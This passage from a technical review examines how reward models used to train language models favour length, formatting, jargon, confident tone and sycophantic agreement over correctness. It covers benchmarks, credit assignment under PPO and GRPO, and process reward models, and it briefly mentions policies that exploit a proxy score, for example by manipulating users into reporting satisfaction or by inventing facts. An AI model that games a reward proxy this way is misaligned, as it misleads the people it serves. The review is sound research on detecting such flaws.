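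The human votes are also noisier for some features than for others. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people choosing at random between the two answers would average 75% on this scale, or about 71% if they could also choose a tie. Actual agreement was 85.7% for vagueness and 80.7% for structure, but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. For sycophancy and length, the majority vote on any one pair is therefore weak evidence of which answer was better, and some of the measured miscalibration probably reflects unreliable majorities. The difference in skew rates for length is harder to attribute to noise, because random voting pulls the human rate towards 50%, and people chose the longer answer only 33.7% of the time.

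The researchers also calculated how the amount of each feature correlated with preference in these pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was slightly negative for the human votes (−0.12) and moderately positive for the reward models' choices (+0.36).

The chatbot judges did no better overall. They chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, and they were most miscalibrated on length and vagueness. So replacing a reward model with a large general-purpose chatbot would not have removed the problem, at least with early 2025 models.

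In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, the answer with a list won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one answer had jargon. In the controlled votes, people chose jargon only 20.9% of the time. This difference is consistent with jargon being a spurious correlate, though the comparison is rough because the voters were different people.

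### Setting surface features against correctness

Skew and miscalibration measure only which version scored higher, so they cannot show whether a surface feature outweighs an error. Fein and colleagues tested this by setting surface features against correctness, without using human votes.

In the length test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each of a set of school mathematics questions up to 100 times, and one correct and one incorrect solution to each were kept. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, which raised their average to 477 words. A reward model that responded only to correctness would score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the lengthening.

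| Reward model | Correlation of score with length on RewardBench 2 | Correct solution scored higher, original length | Correct solution scored higher, lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

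The oldest model, based on a small network called DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. Its accuracy rose to 83.7% when the correct solution was much longer, so it was in effect detecting length. Lengthening a wrong solution would presumably have raised its score just as much.

The four newer models could recognise correct solutions, but were less accurate when those solutions were verbose. AllenAI's model scored the wrong solution above the correct one in about 44% of cases when the wrong one was short and the correct one long, compared with 19% when the lengths were similar. The developers of these models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. Skywork Llama 8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, lost the least accuracy of the four, 7.5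 percentage points.

Length bias can therefore go in either direction. The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. The two studies used different models, kinds of question and instructions for lengthening, so their results do not conflict. A reward model might also favour moderately longer responses and penalise responses three times as long, but neither study tested this.

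Expressions of doubt had a larger and more consistent effect. Using multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, Fein and colleagues compared answers that stated an option directly with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the four possible answers in this order, from best to worst:

1. correct and direct
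2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

The five models often broke this order by scoring a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. When the correct answer was hedged, it beat a direct wrong answer less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the mathematics questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the direct one usually scored higher too. This held in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the exception being AllenAI's model on one set of general-knowledge questions.

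In a related test, the researchers appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and noted which version scored highest. Ideally, the reward model would score the high-confidence version highest on questions it could answer and the low-confidence version highest on the others. The correlation between the top-scoring confidence level and the model's own accuracy was at most 0.35, and nearly zero for DeBERTa.

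The order of the options in the question also affected accuracy. In one version of the test, the question listed the possible answers in a sentence, and the researchers moved the correct one from first place to last without changing its text. Skywork Llama 8B's accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 24.3 percentage points between the two positions, but its accuracy on another benchmark did not change. DeBERTa favoured options listed last, and the other four models favoured those listed first.

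The researchers also tested questions with an added sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was added, the models scored an answer agreeing with the user above the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases. This is a stricter test of sycophancy than the change of tone that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, because agreeing with this user meant being wrong.

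Finally, the researchers looked for a preference for the style of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers to real user prompts and calculated each answer's probability per byte under ten language models. They then subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from each model's own, so a high result meant the text was unusually typical of that model. The average absolute correlation between these results and the reward models' scores was weak, at about 0.1, but some correlations were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 chat models.

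Fein and colleagues' evidence for a style bias is the weakest in their paper because it rests on correlations, with no controlled rewriting. Text to which a newer model assigns high probability may simply be better text, and they acknowledge that style is confounded with content here.

### Altered substance and reasonable preferences

The rewriting experiments would be much weaker evidence if the rewrites had changed the substance of the answers, or if people had good reason to like the features.

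Rewriting a response to change a surface feature sometimes changes its substance too. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length with a sentence saying that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day of aerobic exercise, such as jogging or cycling, and mentions lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. A reward model that scored this version higher might be responding to the extra information rather than its length. There is also no objective standard for the quality of a rewrite. *RATE* relies on reading samples to judge it, and in one sample, the rewrite of a neutral question about folding clothes asked whether the user wanted them "frustratingly square".

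Human votes on the same pairs partly address this concern, because the voters saw whatever GPT-4o had added or lost. For most pairs, the majority still chose the shorter version, so people did not generally think the additions were worth the extra words. A reward model may still have noticed useful details that the voters missed. The voters were members of the public recruited online for tasks lasting three to four minutes, and their agreement with one another on length was poor.

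The vagueness rewrites changed the substance of the answers by design. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to touch on many aspects without enough detail in one version, and to go into more depth on a single aspect in the other. Leaving out the details makes an answer to a technical question worse, so a reward model that favours the vague version fails to detect a loss of substance. Three of the paper's own researchers voted on these pairs because the questions needed expertise, but they also knew what the study was testing.

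People may reasonably like some of these features. They chose the list about as often as the reward models did, so the human votes support the models' preference for lists. The votes don't support the models on jargon, but GPT-4o had instructions to write the jargon versions for technically proficient readers, and specialists might have voted differently from the general public.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such mixed results. It argues that features like length are partly informative about quality. A reward model that gives length some weight is therefore not necessarily making a mistake, and judging whether the weight is right requires an outside standard.

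Human votes are one such standard and correctness is another. The tests of hedging and option order by Fein and colleagues are the least open to either objection. Their edits followed fixed templates, so a language model could not have introduced other changes, and preferring confident prose does not justify scoring a wrong answer above a correct one. Their length test is more open to objection because a fairly small model rewrote each solution once to make it longer, and it may have added mistakes or clumsy explanations. All of these tests also require questions with a known answer. Developers rely on reward models for advice, explanation and most other open-ended writing because no such answer exists, and the only check there is more human judgement.

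## Evidence that reward models detect differences in substance

Surface features cannot fully explain modern reward models' choices. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on correct and wrong solutions of similar length to school mathematics problems. The four newer models scored the correct solution higher 75% to 85% of the time, whereas a model that judged only length would have done so about half the time. Researchers have since built larger tests to measure how small an error reward models can detect and how much attractive formatting it takes to hide one.

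### What pretraining contributes

A reward model is built from a pretrained language model and keeps what that model learned, which may include information about whether an answer is true. The linear head that computes the reward can use this information directly.

Let h be the hidden state and w the head's weights, so that the score is w · h. Suppose that correcting an error moves h by a distance d along some direction u, whatever the topic. A head with weight c on that direction will raise the score by cd for the correction. Preference training then only has to find a suitable c, and needn't teach the network any arithmetic. (In practice, training usually adjusts the layers below the head as well.)

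In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from a range of language models. On mathematics, the starting model mattered far more than the choice of preference data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is itself strong at mathematics, outperformed Llama-based reward models ten times their size. Reward models built on two chatbots with the same base model but different later training also had different strengths. These comparisons indirectly suggest that a reward model's ability comes partly from its starting model, but they don't locate that ability in the hidden state.

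### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answer to most prompts, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the style of the better chatbot. For questions about world knowledge, GPT-4o inserted a factual error into a correct answer, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and coding, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and used known solutions and unit tests to select one right answer and one wrong one. The safety section compares refusals with compliant answers, so the differences there are much less subtle.

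Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

One prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The concise correct answer says that the cat is a thought experiment illustrating quantum superposition. The concise wrong answer is identical except that it has "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Consider a pure surface detector that gives every concise answer 0, every detailed one 1 and every Markdown one 2, whatever they claim about the cat. It would produce these results:

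| Style of the correct answer | Against a concise wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer | Against a Markdown wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Tie | Picks the wrong answer | Picks the wrong answer |
| Detailed | Picks the correct answer | Tie | Picks the wrong answer |
| Markdown | Picks the correct answer | Picks the correct answer | Tie |

The benchmark reports accuracy separately for comparisons in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style ("Easy"), those in which the styles match ("Normal"), and those in which the wrong answer is more elaborate ("Hard"). The surface detector gets 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. If it breaks ties at random, it gets 50% on Normal and 50% overall. Random guessing has the same overall accuracy, but gets 50% at every level.

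Now suppose that being correct adds half a point to the score. This breaks every tie in favor of the correct answer, so Normal accuracy rises to 100%, but Hard accuracy stays at zero and the average is 67%. The invented reward model for the answers about 91, in which layout moved the score by 1.7 and correctness by 0.5, would follow this pattern. If correctness adds one and a half points instead, the reward model fails only when a concise correct answer is compared with a wrong one in Markdown. Hard accuracy is then 67% and the average 89%. Normal accuracy measures whether the score responds to the error at all, and Hard accuracy also depends on whether that response is large enough to outweigh style.

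The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct answer about a cat and 4.47 to a copy with a wrong word, a difference of 0.01. Adding a clause to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

Newer models do much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B*, a reward model released in 2025, averages 92.8% in a comparison table in *Skill-RM* (2026), where chance is 50%. This score is the mean of the three levels, so Hard accuracy must be at least 78.4%, even if the model scored 100% on the other two. It is also the mean of the four subjects, so accuracy in the weakest subject must be at least 71.2%. A model that detected only length and Markdown could not reach these scores.

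*Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives the breakdown for some smaller or differently built models in the same series. For comparison, the first column of figures below shows the best model at RM-Bench's launch in October 2024.

| Accuracy | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | V2-Qwen3-0.6B | V2-Qwen3-1.7B | V2-Qwen3-4B | V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.0% | 90.3% | 93.0% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
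| Normal | 74.7% | 78.0% | 83.4% | 84.7% | 85.7% |
| Hard | 46.6% | 54.8% | 59.7% | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Average | 70.1% | 74.4% | 78.7% | 81.6% | 82.6% |

Easy accuracy barely changes with size, but Hard accuracy rises by 15 percentage points from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. This fits the earlier linear example if larger networks measure substance with less error. Size isn't the only factor, since the 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama averages ten points more than the one based on Qwen.

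The grid suggests that the older model responded to errors, but that style often outweighed them. The model got 74.7% of the Normal comparisons right and 46.6% of the Hard ones, where a pure style detector would score zero. Style outweighed errors especially often in mathematics and coding, where the model's Hard accuracy was only about 30%. This reading is milder than that of Liu, Yao and colleagues, who in 2024 compared the 46.6% with the 50% expected from guessing and concluded that many reward models were closer to style detectors.

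Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) achieved the improvement in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with a standard kind of reward model, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million comparisons. Human annotators had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Language models then used these judgements to label far more pairs than people could. Labels made this way depend more on whether an answer is right than a hurried reader's choices do.

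RM-Bench's pairs are not perfectly matched. The detailed correct answer about Schrödinger's cat mentions that Schrödinger was Austrian and proposed the experiment in 1935, and the wrong one omits both facts. A reward model that gives higher scores to specific details could therefore choose correctly without detecting the error. Physicists would also describe the cat and the atom as entangled, so the error is debatable. The mathematics pairs are better matched in length, with detailed correct answers averaging 500 tokens and wrong ones 504.

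The benchmark also varies only length and Markdown. The model that scores 92.8% here appears to be the one Fein and colleagues called Skywork Llama 8B, which in mathematics scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Its Hard accuracy shows that correctness usually outweighs the two surface features in the benchmark, but other features, such as hedging, can have larger effects.

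### RewardBench 2

RM-Bench takes its prompts from public benchmarks, so a reward model may have trained on similar material. Malik and colleagues reduced this risk in RewardBench 2 by drawing about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. The answers come from 20 language models and some human writers.

For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Good models also succeed less often than they would if they compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer. A model with an independent 85% chance of winning each comparison would beat all three wrong answers only 61% of the time.

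The method for separating right answers from wrong ones differs by subject. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. A program checked whether answers followed instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". The Focus questions pair an on-topic answer with answers that miss the request in some way. The table compares the leading trained reward model in Malik and colleagues' results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model they prompted to act as a judge.

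| Subject | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Focus | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Ties questions, such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must exceed the spread among the correct answers. A model that identified the correct answers but scored "red" far above "green" would lose marks. Ties is the only part of the benchmark that considers the size of score differences as well as their order.

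The highest RewardBench 2 score in *Skill-RM*'s table is 85.0, for its own system. These results are strong evidence that reward models can tell better answers from worse ones, but RewardBench 2, unlike RM-Bench, does not vary substance and style independently. In the Factuality part, for instance, some wrong answers come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes, and that instruction could have affected the writing in other ways.

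### Writing out reasons before scoring

A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict. It may list criteria, compare two answers on each one and then name the better answer. For the question about 91, it could write out the division by 7 and use the result in its verdict.

Reasoning at length seems to help reward models most with errors that a calculation can expose, since it cannot supply facts a model never learned. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists RM-Bench results for eight existing generative reward models and six standard ones, though the standard ones are all fairly old. On mathematics, the best generative model scored 86.4% and the best standard model 71.4%. But the same generative model scored only 54.2% on questions about world knowledge, which is close to chance.

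Part of the mathematics gain came from the starting model. The RM-R1 method scored 83.9% on mathematics when it started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to reason, but only 67.0% when it started from an ordinary chat model of similar size.

More recent results show no clear overall advantage for written reasoning. In *Skill-RM*, a general language model follows a packaged set of evaluation instructions. This method scored 91.5% on RM-Bench with a 27-billion-parameter model and 84.2% with a 122-billion-parameter model. The much smaller Skywork model scored 92.8%.

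A model's written reasons may also have little to do with its verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a generative model by reinforcement learning. In some comparisons they rewarded it for correct verdicts alone, and in others for proper formatting as well. They tested it on human preferences that came with written feedback. Training on the verdict alone raised the share of correct verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered the share of correct judgements on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%, counting only criteria that matched those in the human feedback.

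A model can reach the right verdict from length or style and then write judgements that support it. To discourage this, the researchers trained a separate model to judge one criterion at a time without seeing the verdict, and rewarded the first model for agreeing with it. They also used reference examples to guide the choice of criteria. Accuracy rose to 65.8% on individual criteria and 76.7% on verdicts. Another language model extracted the criteria from the human feedback and did the matching, so these percentages depend partly on its judgement.

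Gehrmann tested whether language models can tell if a summary is supported by its source article. A dedicated model trained on human judgements of summaries correlated with those judgements at 0.59. Prompted language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with large reasoning budgets, reached at most 0.50. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, so they were probably relying on similar features of the text. Quirks in the human annotations may account for some of the dedicated model's lead, since it was trained on the same kind of data.

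### Recovering the features behind a score

A benchmark score doesn't show which differences between two answers affected the result. Researchers can look for these differences by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list, and then trying to describe each feature in words. Movva and colleagues, in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), used sparse autoencoders to find features that predict people's choices in preference datasets, but a reward model trained on the same data may rely on different features.

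In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read two answers that a reward model had scored differently and propose features that might explain the difference. Another language model then added each proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. The researchers used proposals that passed both checks, along with ones that didn't, to train the first model further.

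Requiring both checks guards against a problem that *RATE* identified with single rewrites. If the editing model also tidies the prose, this will tend to raise the score in both cases, making the first check easier to pass and the second harder. In eight of the nine combinations of explainer and reward model, proposals from the fully trained explainer did pass the first check more often than the second.

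Only 38% to 48% of those proposed explanations passed both checks. About a quarter would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random. The rest failed even though a language model had generated them from the actual differences between the answers. A plausible explanation of why one answer scored higher is therefore weak evidence until someone has changed the proposed feature and measured the score again.

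Some of the confirmed features involve substance. In one example, the question is why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. But in a good answer that already said this, moving the statement to the end lowered the score from 7.1 to 5.8. The reward model responded to the order of the information as well as its content.

In a less reassuring example, the task is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which gives v = −1. One answer works through invalid steps to v = 24 and scored 4.8. The other states v = 4, with 95% confidence and no steps, and scored 2.4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first answer lowered its score by 3.6 points, and adding one to the second raised its score by 1.3. The reward model was giving credit for the appearance of working, since the working was wrong. The model was RM-Mistral-7B, an older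 one with a Hard accuracy of only 34.9% on RM-Bench, and newer ones may do better.

### Missing questions and reworded answers

Xu and colleagues found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) that removing the question changed reward models' scores little, although the question should matter to a model that judges correctness. This is unsurprising for an answer like "91 = 7 × 13, so 91 is not prime", which makes the question obvious and can be checked without the prompt. The finding is more worrying for an answer that correctly solves the wrong problem. For example, a reward model would need the question to detect that a valid proof that 93 is not prime doesn't answer a user who asked about 91.

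The Focus results on RewardBench 2 are evidence against the claim that reward models ignore the prompt entirely. Malik and colleagues generated some of the wrong answers by slightly altering the user's request, which can produce a sensible answer to a different question. A reward model that ignored the prompt would struggle to pick the right answer 98.4% of the time, unless the off-topic answers also happened to be worse written. Reward models may use the question when the answers differ in relevance and mostly check internal consistency when they don't.

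If a reward model's score depended only on substance, paraphrasing an answer would not change it. In tests on the benchmark reWordBench (2025), changes that preserved an answer's meaning, or at least the correct ranking, often altered which answer a reward model scored higher. Malik and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle.

A reward model can detect an error and still change its ranking when the answers are reworded. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the correct answer led by 0.01, so almost any effect of wording could reverse the order. Accuracy counts this as a full success before the rewording and a full failure after it. The size of the lead also matters for training, because a policy will produce many wordings that are not in the benchmark.

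### From better rankings to better policies

In best-of-N sampling, developers generate several answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest, with no further training. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers per prompt from the same language model. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers across seven other benchmarks. Because the answers are fixed in advance, this method depends almost entirely on how well the reward model can tell better answers from worse ones.

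The results were different when the same team used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation and measured their performance on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies that averaged around 60. Above a moderate level, better discrimination did not lead to noticeably more credit for correct behaviour. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which may have hidden some differences in how reliably the reward models worked.

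Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped, mainly when the reward model and the policy had started from different language models, and to a lesser extent when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own starting model.

In a smaller experiment, Liu, Yao and colleagues found a more favourable relationship between RM-Bench accuracy and policy results. They compared four reward models, which differed in their preference data, and the policies trained with each one. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy on chat questions produced policies whose evaluation results depended less on length and formatting. Across mathematics, coding and safety tasks, the correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07). All the policies shared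 the same starting model and training settings, and the researchers caution that the relationship may not hold when these vary.

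## How one score is spread over the parts of an answer

A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, but training can only change the probabilities of the individual tokens that the language model writes. The simplest training algorithms give every token in an answer the same credit. Whether correctness or length is then credited depends on how the language model's answers to the same prompt differ.

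### The same push for every token

Suppose a policy gives four answers to the question about 91 equally often, and a reward model scores them like this:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 |

This reward model would get a perfect score on a benchmark because it scores both correct answers above both wrong ones, even when their lengths differ.

To train on these scores, a developer can use the policy-gradient rule, on which proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and many related algorithms build. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. For each sampled answer, the rule moves the policy's weights in the direction

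(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here R is the answer's score, yₜ is the token at position t, and b is a baseline, often the average score for the prompt. Each ∇ term is the direction of weight change that raises one token's log probability fastest. The factor R − b is the same for every token in the answer.

The average score in the table is 0.55, so every token of the long correct answer gets a push of +0.45, including both the heading and "7 × 13". Every token of the long wrong answer gets −0.05, including its true statement that 3 does not divide 91. The same push can change the probability of some tokens more than others, since a token that is already almost certain has little room to rise.

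A single answer can't show which token earned the score, but adding up the pushes over many answers can. If all four answers open with the same word, its pushes are +0.45, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.45, which cancel. The verdict "not prime" appears in the two correct answers, so its pushes total +0.50. A bulleted list appears in the two long answers, so its pushes total +0.40.

### Credit as a covariance

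Dividing those totals by the four samples gives 0.125 for correctness and 0.10 for length. These are the covariances of the two features with the reward. For a feature f that equals 1 when an answer has it and 0 otherwise,

Cov(f, R) = average of f × R − (average of f) × (average of R)

For correctness this is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.125, and for length it is 0.375 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.10.

The covariance measures credit because it determines how much an update changes a feature's frequency. If the update multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + η(R − R̄), where R̄ is the average score and η is a small step size, the frequency of a feature f changes from p to p + η Cov(f, R). With η = 0.1, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 51.25% and the share of long ones from 50% to 51%. This result is exact for a policy that can change each answer's probability separately. Real networks share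 weights between answers, so changing one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of others.

Now suppose that after training, every sampled answer is correct, and half are long and half short. The long ones score 1.0 and the short ones 0.6. Correctness no longer varies, so its covariance with reward is zero, while length still has a covariance of 0.10. All the credit therefore goes to length from this point on, even though the reward model has not changed and would still score a wrong answer half a point lower if the policy produced one.

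Length can receive more credit than correctness well before every answer is correct. When two features vary independently and their effects on the score add up, each feature's covariance with the score is p(1 − p) times its effect, where p is how often the feature occurs. For a policy that is right 90% of the time and long half the time, correctness, with an effect of 0.5, has a covariance of 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045, less than half that of length. A reward model can therefore distinguish right from wrong answers perfectly and still mainly credit surface variation on prompts the policy usually gets right.

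Some algorithms strengthen this effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.20 once all the answers are correct. Dividing by this smaller number raises the credit for length from 0.31 to 0.50, although the reward model's preference for length has not changed.

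Groups of answers that don't differ in substance are common in practice. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes training in which a language model graded eight answers to each prompt against a list of criteria. At one checkpoint, all eight answers got full marks in 41.2% of the groups. In those groups, the criteria could not give one answer more credit than another, but a length penalty or any other term in the reward still could.

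Under the covariance rule, a feature can also gain credit when the reward does not depend on it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy's answers are 40% correct and long, 10% correct and short, 10% wrong and long, and 40% wrong and short. Length has a covariance of 0.15 with this reward. By the time all the answers are correct, 80% of them are long, up from 50%. After that, length gains no more credit, unlike in the first example. Even a perfect checker of answers would have this side effect, because length and correctness are correlated in this policy's samples.

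### Rewards for spans of text

PPO can already spread a score unevenly. In standard RLHF, the score arrives with the last token, and PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict it from the tokens so far. With the algorithm's two discount settings at 1, and leaving out the penalty for drift, the push on token t is

Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is the prediction just before that token. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.55 and rises to 0.9 once the policy has written "91 = 7 × 13", and the final score is 1.0. The first token gets 0.45 and the tokens after the factorisation get only 0.1. But the value model learns from the reward model's scores. If a heading makes a high score more likely, the prediction will jump at the heading.

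A developer can instead place the rewards where the merits and faults occur. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, began by testing this on toxic language. They trained GPT-2 to continue prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, with rewards based on a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. In one version, the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward for each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity rating of the text so far, or a penalty equal to the rise.

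The sentence rewards add up to the single reward minus a constant, so the two versions rank complete texts identically and differ only in where in the text the reward is given. The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one. This averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training on the single reward and 0.081 after training on sentence rewards. The text was also more fluent with sentence rewards, as measured with a larger language model. With sentence rewards, a harmless sentence was no longer penalized for a toxic one before it, and the value model did not have to learn which sentence had caused the penalty.

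Their second experiment also split the reward by type of error. Annotators read answers to factual questions and marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each type. The first scored every part of a sentence between commas or semicolons, the second every sentence, and the third the whole answer. In 30.5% of cases, annotators rated the resulting policy's answers better than those of a policy trained on ordinary comparisons. They rated them worse in 24.5% and tied in the rest. The advantage is small, but the other policy had trained on overall preferences, which is what annotators were judging here.

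Marking errors took annotators about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers. However, it required running more reward models and deciding, for each new task, which errors to look for and how finely to divide the text. The more specific judgements were easier to learn. The model of completeness picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the model of overall preference matched annotators' choices 57.2% of the time.

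Each of the three scores is a new proxy, and favouring one can lower the others. When the researchers removed the relevance score, answers became 76% longer, as the policy copied large amounts of text from the source passages it was given. When they removed the factual score, the policy answered without using the passages and invented much of what it wrote. All 20 of the relevance score's mistakes that the researchers examined concerned background information, which the score sometimes penalised when annotators had found it useful. Giving this score more weight made answers shorter, but also less factual and less complete.

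### Process reward models

In mathematics, the natural unit is a step of the solution. A process reward model estimates the probability pᵢ that step i is correct, given the question and the steps before it. As Lambert explains, training typically minimises

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where the label yᵢ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. An outcome reward model can make similar running predictions, but every step of a solution then has the same label, which records only whether the final answer was right.

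*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The outcome reward model needed no annotators because a program compared final answers with the known ones.

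The outcome reward model agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the labels it was trained on, which record whether the final answer was correct. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the network found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer internally and check it. Training only on outcomes therefore taught the network to detect something closer to sound reasoning, whereas the usual worry is that it teaches shortcuts.

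This carried over to the policies. One policy trained on whether its final answers were right, and another on the outcome reward model's scores. At test time, an outcome reward model chose among 96 solutions from each. Among the chosen solutions with the right final answer, 12.4% of the first policy's contained a wrong step, compared with 5.5% of the second's. One flawed solution multiplied by two because "there are 2 days in a day". The estimates are rough. The first policy's figure is 2.1% if both annotators had to mark a mistake and 22.8% if only one did.

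Step labels added little. With a policy trained on written solutions, choosing answers with the process reward model left flawed reasoning in 3.5% of cases, compared with 4.4% for the outcome reward model. The two models were also not independent, because the process reward model started from the outcome reward model's weights. Uesato and colleagues caution that mathematics may be a special case because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome, for example when a system manipulates users into reporting satisfaction.

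The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which became the paper usually cited for process reward models. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits them with being the first to show that checking steps independently improves mathematical reasoning.

Labelling steps by hand requires people who can follow the mathematics, and Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their labels because annotators disagreed or the problems were ambiguous. Later developers turned to automatic labels. In the Monte Carlo method, a language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the step's label. This label is a new proxy for the step's correctness that also depends on how well the model can finish the problem, since a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak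 one may fail after a correct step.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels did worse than those trained on labels from people or a language model judge. It also found flawed steps in a substantial share of solutions with correct answers, so outcomes may be a poorer guide to reasoning than they were on GSM8K. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, avoided manual step labels by training a second model to write errors that the reward model would miss. Solvers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate with the resulting process reward model than with the strongest alternative they tested.

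### How far step scorers follow the reasoning

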